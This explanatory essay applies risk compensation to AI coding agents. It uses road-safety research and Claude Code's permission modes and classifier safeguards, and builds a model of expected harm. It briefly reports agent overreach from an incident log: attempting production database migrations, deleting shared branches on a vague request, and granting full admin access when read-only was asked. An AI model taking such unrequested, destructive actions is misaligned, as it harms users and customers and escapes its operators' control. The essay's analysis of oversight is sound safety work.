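# Risk compensation with AI agents: whether more careful agents are given wider permissions, and what that does to severe harm

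## What is risk compensation, and how could it apply to AI agents?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they feel better protected. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose much-disputed 1975 study concluded that drivers had cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. A more careful agent does less damage per task. But its operator, the person or firm that decides what the agent may do and how closely anyone watches it, may respond by giving it more power and less supervision. Some of the improvement would then be lost, and in principle all of it could be.

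Suppose a software developer starts using a coding agent and at first reads every command before she lets it run. The agent lists files, runs tests and edits code as she asked, and for months nothing goes wrong. After approving a few thousand commands, she turns the approval prompts off. Then she connects the agent to production, the systems her company's customers depend on, so that it can also fix live problems. Each step is reasonable given what she has seen. But a bad command that would once have needed her approval, and would have damaged only a copy of the code on her laptop, can now affect customers before she knows about it.

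She is invented, but real agents have made the kind of error hers could make. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, includes examples from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, the agent attempted migrations (changes to how a database is organised) against a production database. Anthropic attributed this to an overeager model taking initiative its user had not intended. A more general term is overreach, which means an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

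### How much of the gain can go

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) defines risk compensation by its effects, as one behaviour lowering the probability of an unwanted event and inducing a second behaviour that raises it again. The paper distinguishes this from risk homeostasis, the hypothesis that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it whenever it changes. Homeostasis is a proposed explanation, and it makes a strong claim. If people behaved this way and judged risks correctly, every safety gain would eventually vanish, whereas compensation can be any size.

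The size has a name, the offset: the share of a safety gain that changed behaviour cancels. Say an agent makes one destructive mistake in every 10,000 unchecked commands, and its successor makes one in every 20,000. An operator who runs 100,000 unchecked commands a year should expect ten such mistakes from the old agent and five from the new one. What the operator actually gets depends on what happens to the number of commands. (These figures are made up.)

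| Unchecked commands a year, new agent | Expected mistakes | Offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 5 | none |
| 150,000 | 7.5 | partial (half the gain) |
| 200,000 | 10 | full |
| 300,000 | 15 | more than full |

In the last row, the better agent causes more accidents than the worse one did. The operator may still be happy with the result, since the agent has done three times as much work. Risk compensation can therefore be a reasonable choice. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about drugs that prevent HIV infection, traces the concept to a "risk equilibrium", in which people accept some perceived risk to their health in exchange for the benefits of an activity. When the risk falls, more of the activity becomes worthwhile.

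Research on face masks gives a good example of a partial offset. In Paris in 2021, experimenters asked pedestrians for directions from one metre away, sometimes wearing a surgical mask, while an observer recorded how close the pedestrians came. People came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter was masked. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, people chose a distance 12 to 18% shorter when the character wore a mask, but those whose estimate of the infection risk did not change showed no credible change in distance. This second finding justifies the word "compensation" because it links the behaviour to the feeling of safety. Aranguren and colleagues then modelled contagion using their results, with assumptions chosen to make a full offset as likely as possible (a mask that only halves the risk, and people who step 15 centimetres closer because of it). Masks still reduced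 the overall risk in every case they modelled.

This offers little reassurance about agents, because an operator can multiply an agent's workload by a hundred, while there is a limit to how close a pedestrian can step.

### How an agent gets its permissions

An agent's permissions are the systems, data and actions it may use, and the rules about which of them need approval first. Claude Code is a convenient example because its settings are well documented, and one request shows how they differ. A user types "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work on the same code), possibly meaning only the branches on their own machine. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out the ones that look old, and writes a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example, too, from its incident log.

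With approval prompts on, the agent stops and asks before running a command such as a deletion, which goes ahead only if the user allows it. Claude Code calls this setting Manual mode, and according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, it covers most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The weak point is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts.

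Users can reduce permission prompts with allow rules, which give standing permission for a type of command. A narrow rule might let the agent run one test suite without asking, while a broad rule might let it run any shell command, including the deletion. Deny rules block matching commands regardless of other settings.

A sandbox limits what a command can touch while it runs, so it gives protection even when nobody has looked at the command. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default, so the attempt to delete branches on a remote server would fail. But the sandbox needs more configuration for every new thing the agent has to reach.

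In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks risky actions before they run, instead of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Here the classifier should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the action is destructive and hard to undo. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Routine edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

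Bypass mode turns off the prompts without replacing them with another check, so the agent can delete the branches without approval. Deny rules still apply, and Claude Code still has a safeguard against recognised commands to wipe the user's home directory, unless the user has turned that off too. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the machine it runs on.

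Auto-approve here means any setting in which the agent acts without asking a person each time. Whether a move to auto mode counts as loosening depends on where the user started. Anthropic's engineers say it is a substantial improvement for someone in bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. The user doesn't always make the move. Manual mode was the default for new sessions until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching them to auto mode, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has broadly similar settings, called Auto-review and Full Access.

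### Three ways to spend a safety gain

When an AI agent improves, its operator can leave every setting alone and have fewer accidents, or change the settings to get more work from the agent and accept a smaller drop in accidents.

One way to widen an agent's permissions is to give it access to more systems, more data, or more powerful credentials, which raises the damage a single error can do. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. An agent without permission to grant roles could not have made this mistake.

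Another is to require fewer approvals, through allow rules, auto mode or bypass mode. This raises the share of errors that take effect. The size of the increase depends on how many errors the approver was catching, which may be very few if they were tired.

The third is longer unsupervised runs. The agent takes more steps between human checks, so an early misunderstanding can affect more of the work before anyone sees it. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has their finished code changes ready for review in the morning. Long runs depend on fewer approvals, because an agent that stops for permission every few minutes needs someone there to grant it.

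Together these make up an agent's exposure, which is how many consequential actions it takes, how few of them anyone checks, and how much damage each could do. Later review can make up for some of the lost checking. A developer who lets the agent edit files freely but reads the changes before using them has given up little protection, because she can discard them. Later review does not protect her in the same way against severe harm, meaning damage that cannot readily be undone or that reaches production systems, money or outsiders.

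### Complacency, moral hazard and rebound

Several other things can make an operator less careful or an agent busier, and they are easy to mistake for risk compensation.

Automation complacency means watching less without ever deciding to. If the developer had kept the prompts on and stopped reading them, that would be complacency. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of AI agents that manage people's privacy settings, raises the concern that users may hand all vigilance over to the agent and lose the ability to notice when it oversteps. Complacency doesn't change the settings, so it won't show up in a record of permission changes. People can also loosen their settings and keep paying attention. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted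 it more often while it worked, which suggests they were still paying attention.

Moral hazard is taking a risk because somebody else will bear the loss if it goes wrong. The literature does not always distinguish it from risk compensation; *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, for example, treats the two terms as synonyms. A useful test is whether the operator would behave the same way if the whole loss fell on them. The developer who connects her agent to production because she believes it is careful is showing risk compensation. If she does it because the customers will bear the loss, that is moral hazard, and she might be doing both.

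In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) propose that when an agent's task fails halfway, the system should automatically carry out a remedy for the user, such as getting a deposit back. They worry that if recovery became easy and reliable, developers might put less effort into checking what the user wanted in the first place. As in risk compensation, feeling protected would make developers less careful, but users would bear the failures that recovery doesn't fix. Bhatia and Neuman offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

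The rebound effect comes from energy economics. When cars burn less fuel per mile, driving costs less and people drive more. The same could happen with agents even if nobody's sense of danger changes. If the price of running an agent halves, a firm may run twice as many, and accidents would rise with the volume. When developers stop approving an agent's actions, rebound is hard to distinguish from risk compensation, because approval prompts take up developers' time as well as offering protection. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may be rebound and some may arise because keener users choose auto mode, but the figure alone cannot show how much comes from each.

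### The two claims

For risk compensation to undo the benefit of better agents, two things have to be true.

The first is that better judgment causes wider permissions. A more careful agent would make fewer visible mistakes, so the operator would think it less dangerous and loosen the settings. There is some evidence for the middle step. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found users significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake, so an agent's performance does affect the access it gets. But people also loosen their settings for reasons unrelated to trust. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, and they might have done that with a clumsy agent too. The test is whether the same operator would have kept tighter settings if the agent had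 been less careful. The developer probably would have, though over those months her opinion of the agent improved and the agent itself may not have.

The second claim is that wider permissions cancel the safety gained from more careful agents. This can be false even when the first claim is true, as it was with the masks. It also has to be checked separately for severe harm, because an operator can end up with fewer mistakes overall but worse ones if the remaining mistakes now happen in production. The second claim matters even if the first is false. If permissions widen because of fatigue or a vendor's new default, and severe harm rises, this isn't risk compensation, but a firm that loses its database is harmed just as much.

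## How much safety did drivers give back when cars became safer?

In 1938 the psychologists Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes alone would not make cars safer to drive, because a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and goes back to leaving the same relative margin. In 1949 the road researcher Smeed agreed that drivers would nearly always make some adjustment of this kind, but he saw no reason for the number of accidents to return to exactly its old level. Both views appear in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans. Since then researchers have measured how people responded to belts, brakes, airbags, helmets and painted crossings, and on the whole Smeed was right, except in the case of brakes.

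### Peltzman's estimate

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required car makers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. To find out whether these rules had reduced deaths, Sam Peltzman, an economist then at UCLA, estimated how many people would have died without them.

He used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. According to Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a literature review, he took the years before regulation and fitted an equation relating the death rate to alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a trend over time. The equation was in logarithms, roughly:

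ln(death rate) = a + b₁ ln(alcohol) + b₂ ln(youth) + b₃ ln(speed) + … + trend

Each *b* gives the percentage change in the death rate that goes with a one per cent change in that factor. He then projected the equation into the regulated years to estimate what the death rate would have been if regulation had done nothing. If the actual rate was lower, the difference would represent the lives saved.

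He found no gap. A second analysis, comparing places instead of years, gave the same result. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints the conclusion he said he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". But deaths among car occupants had fallen while deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen, and there were more accidents that damaged only property.

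Peltzman explained this with a quantity he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and anything else a driver gets by giving up some safety. A safer car lowers the risk that comes with each extra bit of intensity, so drivers take more of it. The theory predicts the direction of this response but not its size. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, a post by the economist David Henderson, compares it to the law of demand, under which people buy more of something when its price falls but don't necessarily spend more on it in total. Henderson also gives an example of the reverse response, in which he slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 when his seven-year-old daughter unbuckled her belt to reach a book. At the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, Henderson argued that being able to drive more intensely is itself a benefit. Peltzman was asking only whether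 the law had achieved its goal.

Peltzman's method attributes any gap between the actual and projected death rates to regulation, so an error in the projection can look like an effect of the rules or hide one. Critics who rechecked the data reported numerous errors and found that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before regulation. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also contrasted the result with studies in which belts and the mandated designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Those studies alone do not refute Peltzman's claim that drivers had more crashes and hit more people outside the car, which could be true even if any given crash had become more survivable.

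Crandall and Graham (1984), as summarised by Vrolix, extended Peltzman's series to 1981 and added factors he had left out, such as the average weight of cars and the shares of driving on rural roads and limited-access highways. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

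The most damaging evidence against Peltzman's account came from *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981), which examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Allowing for the type and age of vehicle, it estimated that the federal standards had prevented some 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account requires more. Drivers of regulated cars may have differed from other drivers in ways the analysis missed, but they would have had to be much more careful to produce a gap that large.

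The weaker claim that drivers took somewhat more risk still holds up, and Peltzman made that claim too. The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a shorter study he also published in 1975, calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

### A fixed appetite for risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people try to restore a target level of risk, so a safety measure can change the accident rate only temporarily unless it changes that target.

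Wilde's best-known example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Everyone expected danger, but deaths and injuries immediately dropped sharply. Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their old level within a year, by which time drivers had got used to the change. Wilde's theory leads him to recommend rewarding people for not having accidents. He cites two American mines whose incentive plans ran for 11 and 12 years, and where days lost to accidents fell to about 11% and 2% of the earlier level. Ordinary incentives would explain these large reductions as well as homeostasis does.

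Evans thought the theory was plainly false, and he gave a useful way to see why. Write ΔS_eng for the safety improvement that engineers expect if nobody changes their behaviour, and ΔS_act for the one that actually happens. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

where *f* measures how people respond. If a guardrail should cut deaths by 10% and *f* is −0.4, deaths fall by 6%, and the offset is 40%. Homeostasis needs *f* to be −1 every time. Evans collected 24 comparisons of expected and actual changes, including measures that were supposed to make roads safer and changes (such as smaller cars) that were supposed to make them more dangerous, and found examples all the way from improvements larger than expected to measures that made things worse.

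Evans also pointed to differences in risk that are hard to reconcile with a fixed target. Deaths per mile travelled in the United States were more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and more than 800% higher on some rural main roads than on urban Interstates. Wilde's target is for risk per hour, not per mile, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion would bring gaps that large close to zero.

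No result could count against homeostasis if its defenders can reply that the target itself must have fallen since 1921. They could explain unchanged accidents by an unchanged target, and fewer accidents by a lower one. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) reports that the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik raised this objection in 2004. The Swedish episode shows that drivers take more care when they feel in danger, but ordinary risk compensation predicts that too, without any fixed target.

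### Brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops sooner. A German forecast based on past crashes suggested that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

Researchers in Munich tested this on a taxi fleet by randomly assigning drivers to cars that were identical except that only some had ABS. Random assignment matters because people who choose to buy ABS may already drive differently. The ABS taxis had fewer accidents of some kinds and more of others, with no overall reduction. In the fuller results that Vrolix reports, their accident rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers drove faster, cornered more sharply, kept less accurately to their lanes and had more near-misses.

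Accounts of the trial differ on how severe the accidents were. Evans interpreted the 1987 results as showing that the extra crashes were milder than the ones ABS prevented, which would still leave a smaller safety gain. Vrolix describes a later analysis of one year's accidents at the same company, which found no difference in severity and more accidents among ABS taxis on slippery roads. The trial therefore supports a full offset in the number of crashes, but it is unclear how much of the reduction in harm was offset.

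Other studies measured either how drivers behaved or how often they crashed. In Oslo, taxis with ABS followed the car in front at a gap of 2.2 seconds, while taxis without it left 2.8 seconds. In a Canadian experiment with 81 drivers, those who had been shown the extra control ABS gives drove faster through curves than the others. American crash records from the early 1990s show that cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads and 30% more likely to be hit from behind, which nearly cancel out. The increase in being hit from behind may have nothing to do with risk-taking, since a car that stops quickly is harder for the driver behind to avoid. But on dry roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to hit the car ahead, which is easier to explain by drivers leaving less room. An Australian analysis of crashes from 1987 to 1998 found no net change in risk across all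 types of crash, because cars with ABS left the road more often.

Antilock brakes (ABS) also didn't fit Peltzman's account, in which safer cars shift deaths from occupants to people outside the car. In a 1997 study of General Motors cars that had switched to ABS, fatal crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles became less common, while those that killed the ABS cars' own occupants rose by about 24%. Risk compensation may not explain all of this rise either, because a car that can still steer under hard braking can also steer off the road.

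Two older experiments give clearer evidence because they measure how much of a physical safety margin drivers used up. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but still had more grip to spare. In a test on private roads, Evans and a colleague asked drivers to pull out across the path of an oncoming car, sometimes with their own car's acceleration restricted. Unrestricted acceleration gave drivers 0.50 seconds more margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the improvement.

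### Seat belts

Seat belts are the most studied case and the most disputed. Someone wearing a belt in the front seat is 40 to 50% less likely to die in a given crash. To test whether belts also encourage reckless driving, researchers look for rising deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect.

Some studies found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose after seat-belt laws. When Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the United States, Evans and Graham (a different Evans) studied all fifty states from 1975 to 1987 and found that deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%. In states with secondary enforcement, where police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping them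 for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

These percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year on American roads in the 1980s and 1990s. An 8% fall in occupant deaths is 2,800 fewer deaths a year. Even a 14.3% rise across all non-occupant deaths would add only about 700, offsetting a quarter of that reduction.

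Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, argued that even this much compensation may not exist. Many earlier studies compared deaths before and after a single law, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort the result. The few that used data on actual belt use had another problem. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths rise together and belts seem to cause the deaths. Cohen and Einav had yearly figures on belt use for every state from 1983 to 1997, and they used the timing of the laws to isolate the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. With the older method, they also found that belts appeared to increase deaths among non-occupants. With the correction, that effect was no longer statistically significant, and belts still saved occupants' lives.

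They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the federal government's figure of 5,536. Their test can't show whether compensation explains any of that difference, because extra recklessness that kills only the people inside the car would reduce the measured benefit of belts without increasing pedestrian deaths.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced this result, added the years up to 2019, and used newer statistical methods designed for laws that take effect at different times in different places. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The main estimates showed no effect on non-occupant deaths. Those deaths rose in a few alternative estimates, mostly ones that gave populous states more weight, so a small offset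 remains possible.

Small experiments give mixed results on whether people drive less carefully with a belt. In a go-cart study, people sped up when they put on a belt after first driving without one. On a Dutch motorway, drivers who did not normally wear belts drove faster when researchers made them wear one, and people new to wearing belts were still driving faster and following more closely at a later check. Evans describes a test-track study that found no such change. Some drivers probably do respond to a belt, but too little to show clearly in national death statistics.

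### Airbags, race cars and helmets

Studies of airbags in the early 1990s relied on insurance claims. Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard, and found that injury claim rates rose relative to other cars for 16 of them. Later work with more models found the same pattern in some years and no effect in others. An analysis of fatal accidents in Virginia in 1993 found that drivers of cars with airbags caused an unusually large share of the crashes they were in. But people who bought these cars may have differed from other drivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering addressed this problem in 2006 with data on individual drivers, and their results supported an offsetting response to airbags and anti-lock brakes. In his 2024 lecture slides, *Perspectives on Highway Safety*, Mannering still treats the choice of car and the response to it as effects that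 can occur together, which makes them hard to separate using crash records alone.

The contrast between accidents and injuries is sharper in motor racing. After NASCAR, the American stock-car series, made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared but accidents per race increased, according to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison quoted by Econlib. Whether the rule made racing safer therefore depends on whether safety is measured by crashes or by serious injuries.

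The evidence that bicycle helmets protect cyclists is much better than the evidence on whether they change how people ride. Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty (2023), in *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, reviewed the existing meta-analyses and concluded that helmets help cyclists who crash, at any age and in any type of crash, and most of all against severe head injuries. The studies of riding behaviour summarised in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) have mixed results. In some, helmets made no difference to speed, and in another they made men ride faster but not women.

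*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on tests of risk-taking, even though the helmet could not protect them from anything in the test and the researchers had presented it only as a mount. If this holds up outside the laboratory, protective equipment could affect decisions even about risks it does not protect against. One experiment with laboratory measures is not enough to show that it does.

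### How often, and at whose expense

| Safety measure | Offset | Who bore it | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seat belts | None detected in the best studies; perhaps a small one | Pedestrians and cyclists, if anyone | Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues |
| Studded tyres | Partial | The driver | Evans |
| Faster acceleration | Partial (about three quarters) | The driver | Evans |
| Race-car neck restraints | More crashes, far fewer serious injuries | Drivers, in extra crashes | Econlib |
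| Anti-lock brakes | About full in number of crashes | Often the car's own occupants | Vrolix |
| Painted crosswalks | More than full | Pedestrians | Evans |

The last row comes from a five-year study of 400 painted crosswalks and 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 pedestrians in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the others. More people used the painted ones, which explains part of the difference, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. The paint apparently made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers any more careful. In the psychologist Klebelsberg's general model of such cases, safety falls whenever people's sense of safety rises by more than their actual safety.

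This table can't show how often each outcome truly occurs, because researchers did not randomly select the safety measures they studied. Vrolix specifically summarises the seat-belt studies that favour compensation, and Evans thought most of his estimates too uncertain to give *f* a number. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. When a measure protects people in a crash, drivers usually offset only part of the benefit, or too little to detect. Full offsets are uncommon and occur mainly where the measure makes the car easier to control. Masliah similarly concludes that adaptation tends to reduce the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it.

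Lund and O'Neill, cited by Vrolix, suggested in 1986 that drivers would respond more to measures that prevent crashes than to measures that reduce injuries. Drivers can feel better brakes every time they use them, but they don't notice an airbag until it goes off. Evans made the related point that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control people's speed than the risk of dying, because the fine is likely enough to think about.

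### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund, an injury-prevention researcher, turned these patterns into a checklist in a lecture published in 2000. People are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no reason to behave differently, or if someone tightly controls their behaviour. Compensation is more likely when none of these conditions holds. The checklist is a rule of thumb and does not predict how much people will compensate.

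An operator deciding on an agent's permissions seems to face none of the four obstacles, but this is an inference from the road evidence, since Hedlund was writing about drivers.

Operators see an agent's work every day, much as drivers feel their brakes, but they mostly see ordinary competence, such as whether the tests pass and whether the agent understood the request. They can't easily see whether rare destructive mistakes have become rarer. An agent could therefore become much more pleasant to work with and only slightly less dangerous, and its operator would respond to how pleasant it had become.

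**Effect.** A better agent changes the operator's job. There are fewer mistakes to correct, and approving each action feels increasingly pointless.

The interruption from approval prompts is small and constant, like the risk of a fine for a driver, while losing a database is terrible and very unlikely, like a crash. If people weigh these as drivers do, the interruption will usually matter more to them.

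**Control.** A developer working alone can change her agent's permission settings whenever she likes. Hedlund noted that traffic laws give only nominal control over drivers because police rarely enforce them strictly. A firm can have more control over its developers if its administrators decide centrally which permissions are available. Operators' employers can change this condition more easily than the other three.

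The road evidence also suggests that drivers compensate more for some safety improvements than for others. A more careful agent is like better brakes, because it prevents accidents and people notice it in daily use. A backup that nobody thinks about until they need it is more like a belt or an airbag, because it only limits the damage. If the comparison holds, operators will compensate more for better judgment than for better backups. No experiment on agents has tested this, and a backup that a developer checks every morning might make her bolder too.

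### Where the comparison fails

A seat belt protects drivers without making decisions for them, so a driver who speeds up because of it can still slow down on ice. By contrast, an operator who removes an approval step hands an AI agent some of the judgment needed to notice a hazard. Driver-assistance systems are a closer comparison because they take over part of the driving, and in simulators some drivers using adaptive cruise control took back control too late. Drivers also adjust their speed from moment to moment, while permissions granted when risks seem low stay in force until someone changes them.

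Wider permissions also give the agent new ways to fail. Unlike a seat belt, an agent makes decisions, and its record with narrower access may be a poor guide to how it will use an administrator's credentials. Engineers can measure how well a belt protects people in a crash, which leaves only the driver's response uncertain. With an agent, the amount of protection may itself change when the operator responds by widening its permissions.

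Road researchers also usually measure deaths per mile, or adjust for miles driven, because they want to know whether driving became more dangerous. A safety feature that made people drive twice as far at the same risk per mile would look harmless in most of this research, even though it would double deaths. This matters for AI agents because one of the main things operators want from a better agent is more work done.

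Finally, drivers have a strong reason to keep some of the added safety, since they are in the car. The 1997 study of anti-lock brakes suggests that even this does not always restrain them. An operator whose agent damages a customer's data may lose money or a job, but the customer may lose more. The offset for agents could therefore be larger than the partial offset usually found on the roads.

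## When would a more careful agent leave total harm the same or higher?

Total harm stays the same or rises when an agent's exposure grows by at least the same factor as its failure rate falls. If a new agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per action, giving it five times the exposure halves the harm, while fifteen times the exposure raises it by half. Unlike a rate such as deaths per mile, total harm also depends on how much extra work operators give a better agent.

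### The accounting

The harm an agent should be expected to do in a year is

H = N × p × m × L

where N is the number of consequential actions it attempts, p is the chance that any one of them is harmful, m is the share of harmful actions that no check stops, and L is the mean loss when one goes through. Better judgment lowers p. Longer unsupervised runs raise N, fewer approvals raise m, and broader access raises L. Exposure is N × m × L.

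Two published papers use closely related formulas. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, times the severity. They apply this to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release, and estimate that tighter oversight would have cut the loss by 83% and better testing by 90%. But both estimates rely on a failure probability worked out backwards from that one loss, so they only illustrate the formula. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, adapt the formula that banks use for loan losses and split L into the severity of the harm and a "blast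 radius".

Suppose p falls by a factor of r and exposure grows by a factor of x. Then

H after ÷ H before = x ÷ r

and harm stays the same when x = r. So the break-even factor for a tenfold fall in the failure rate is ten. The offset is (x − 1) ÷ (r − 1), which means that an operator who answers a tenfold fall with 5.5 times the exposure gives back half the gain.

Of the three parts of exposure, m can't exceed 1, while N and L have no built-in limit. Removing checks that miss half of all harmful actions can therefore at most double the harm, and an agent with half the failure rate would make up for it. Removing checks that miss only 2% multiplies the harm by 50. How much real checks catch has to be measured.

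The same condition can be written with elasticities, which are ratios of percentage changes. If N rises by a%, m by b% and L by c% for each 1% fall in p, then for small changes harm falls when a + b + c is less than 1 and rises when it is more than 1. With elasticities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, an operator's responses cancel about 90% of the reduction in harm that a small fall in p would otherwise bring, although each response is modest.

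These elasticities need not all be positive. In three experiments reported in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), people took more risk when the automation was more reliable, but less when the level of automation was higher. An agent that improves and also takes over more of the job could therefore both encourage and discourage risk-taking by its operator. The experiments measured risk-taking, not permission settings, so they are only weak evidence about how operators would set permissions.

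### Fewer incidents, more harm

All the figures in this example are invented. An operator replaces an agent with one that is one-tenth as likely to do something harmful, gives it three times as much work, and relaxes approvals so that checks miss 80% of harmful actions instead of 50%. The operator also gives the new agent broader access, which either doubles or triples the mean loss.

| | Old agent | New agent, mean loss doubles | New agent, mean loss triples |
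| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions attempted (N) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance that an action is harmful (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share that no check stops (m) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful actions that go through | 50 | 24 | 24 |
| Mean loss (L) | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Total harm (H) | $50,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 |

If the mean loss doubles, exposure grows 9.6 times (3 × 1.6 × 2), just under the break-even factor of ten, so total harm falls by 4%. If the mean loss triples, exposure grows 14.4 times and total harm rises by 44%.

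A manager who tracked incidents would see them fall from 50 to 24 in both cases. Incidents per action would fall even more, by 84%. Neither number depends on L, so the manager couldn't use them to judge whether the new permissions had left the firm better or worse off.

Looking at the cost of each incident may not help either. Suppose the new access lets one harmful action in a thousand destroy a database worth $2 million, while the rest still cost $1,000 each. The mean loss is then about $3,000, as in the last column. But with 24 incidents a year, it would take about 40 years on average to lose the database. Until then, incidents would look the same as before and happen half as often.

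*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the violations are. The severity score uses only the worst violation in each task that has one, so tasks without violations can't dilute it. But it can only reflect bad events that occur in testing. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, Srivastava (2026) asks the operator of any system that acts at scale to write down at least one severe but plausible loss and consider whether the organisation could withstand it. The operator doesn't have to estimate the probability of the loss. Srivastava has not tested whether this improves decisions.

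In the database example, no improvement in p could have kept severe harm from rising. The old agent couldn't reach the database, so its expected harm from losing it was zero, and any chance that the new agent loses the database is an increase. The break-even factor applies only to harms that were already possible.

### When the factors affect each other

So far p has depended only on the agent, not on its permissions. Srivastava and Sah make the same assumption, treating the failure probability as independent of the level of automation. In *R-BED*, Srivastava drops that assumption and makes every factor depend on the configured system, meaning the model with its tools, permissions and safeguards.

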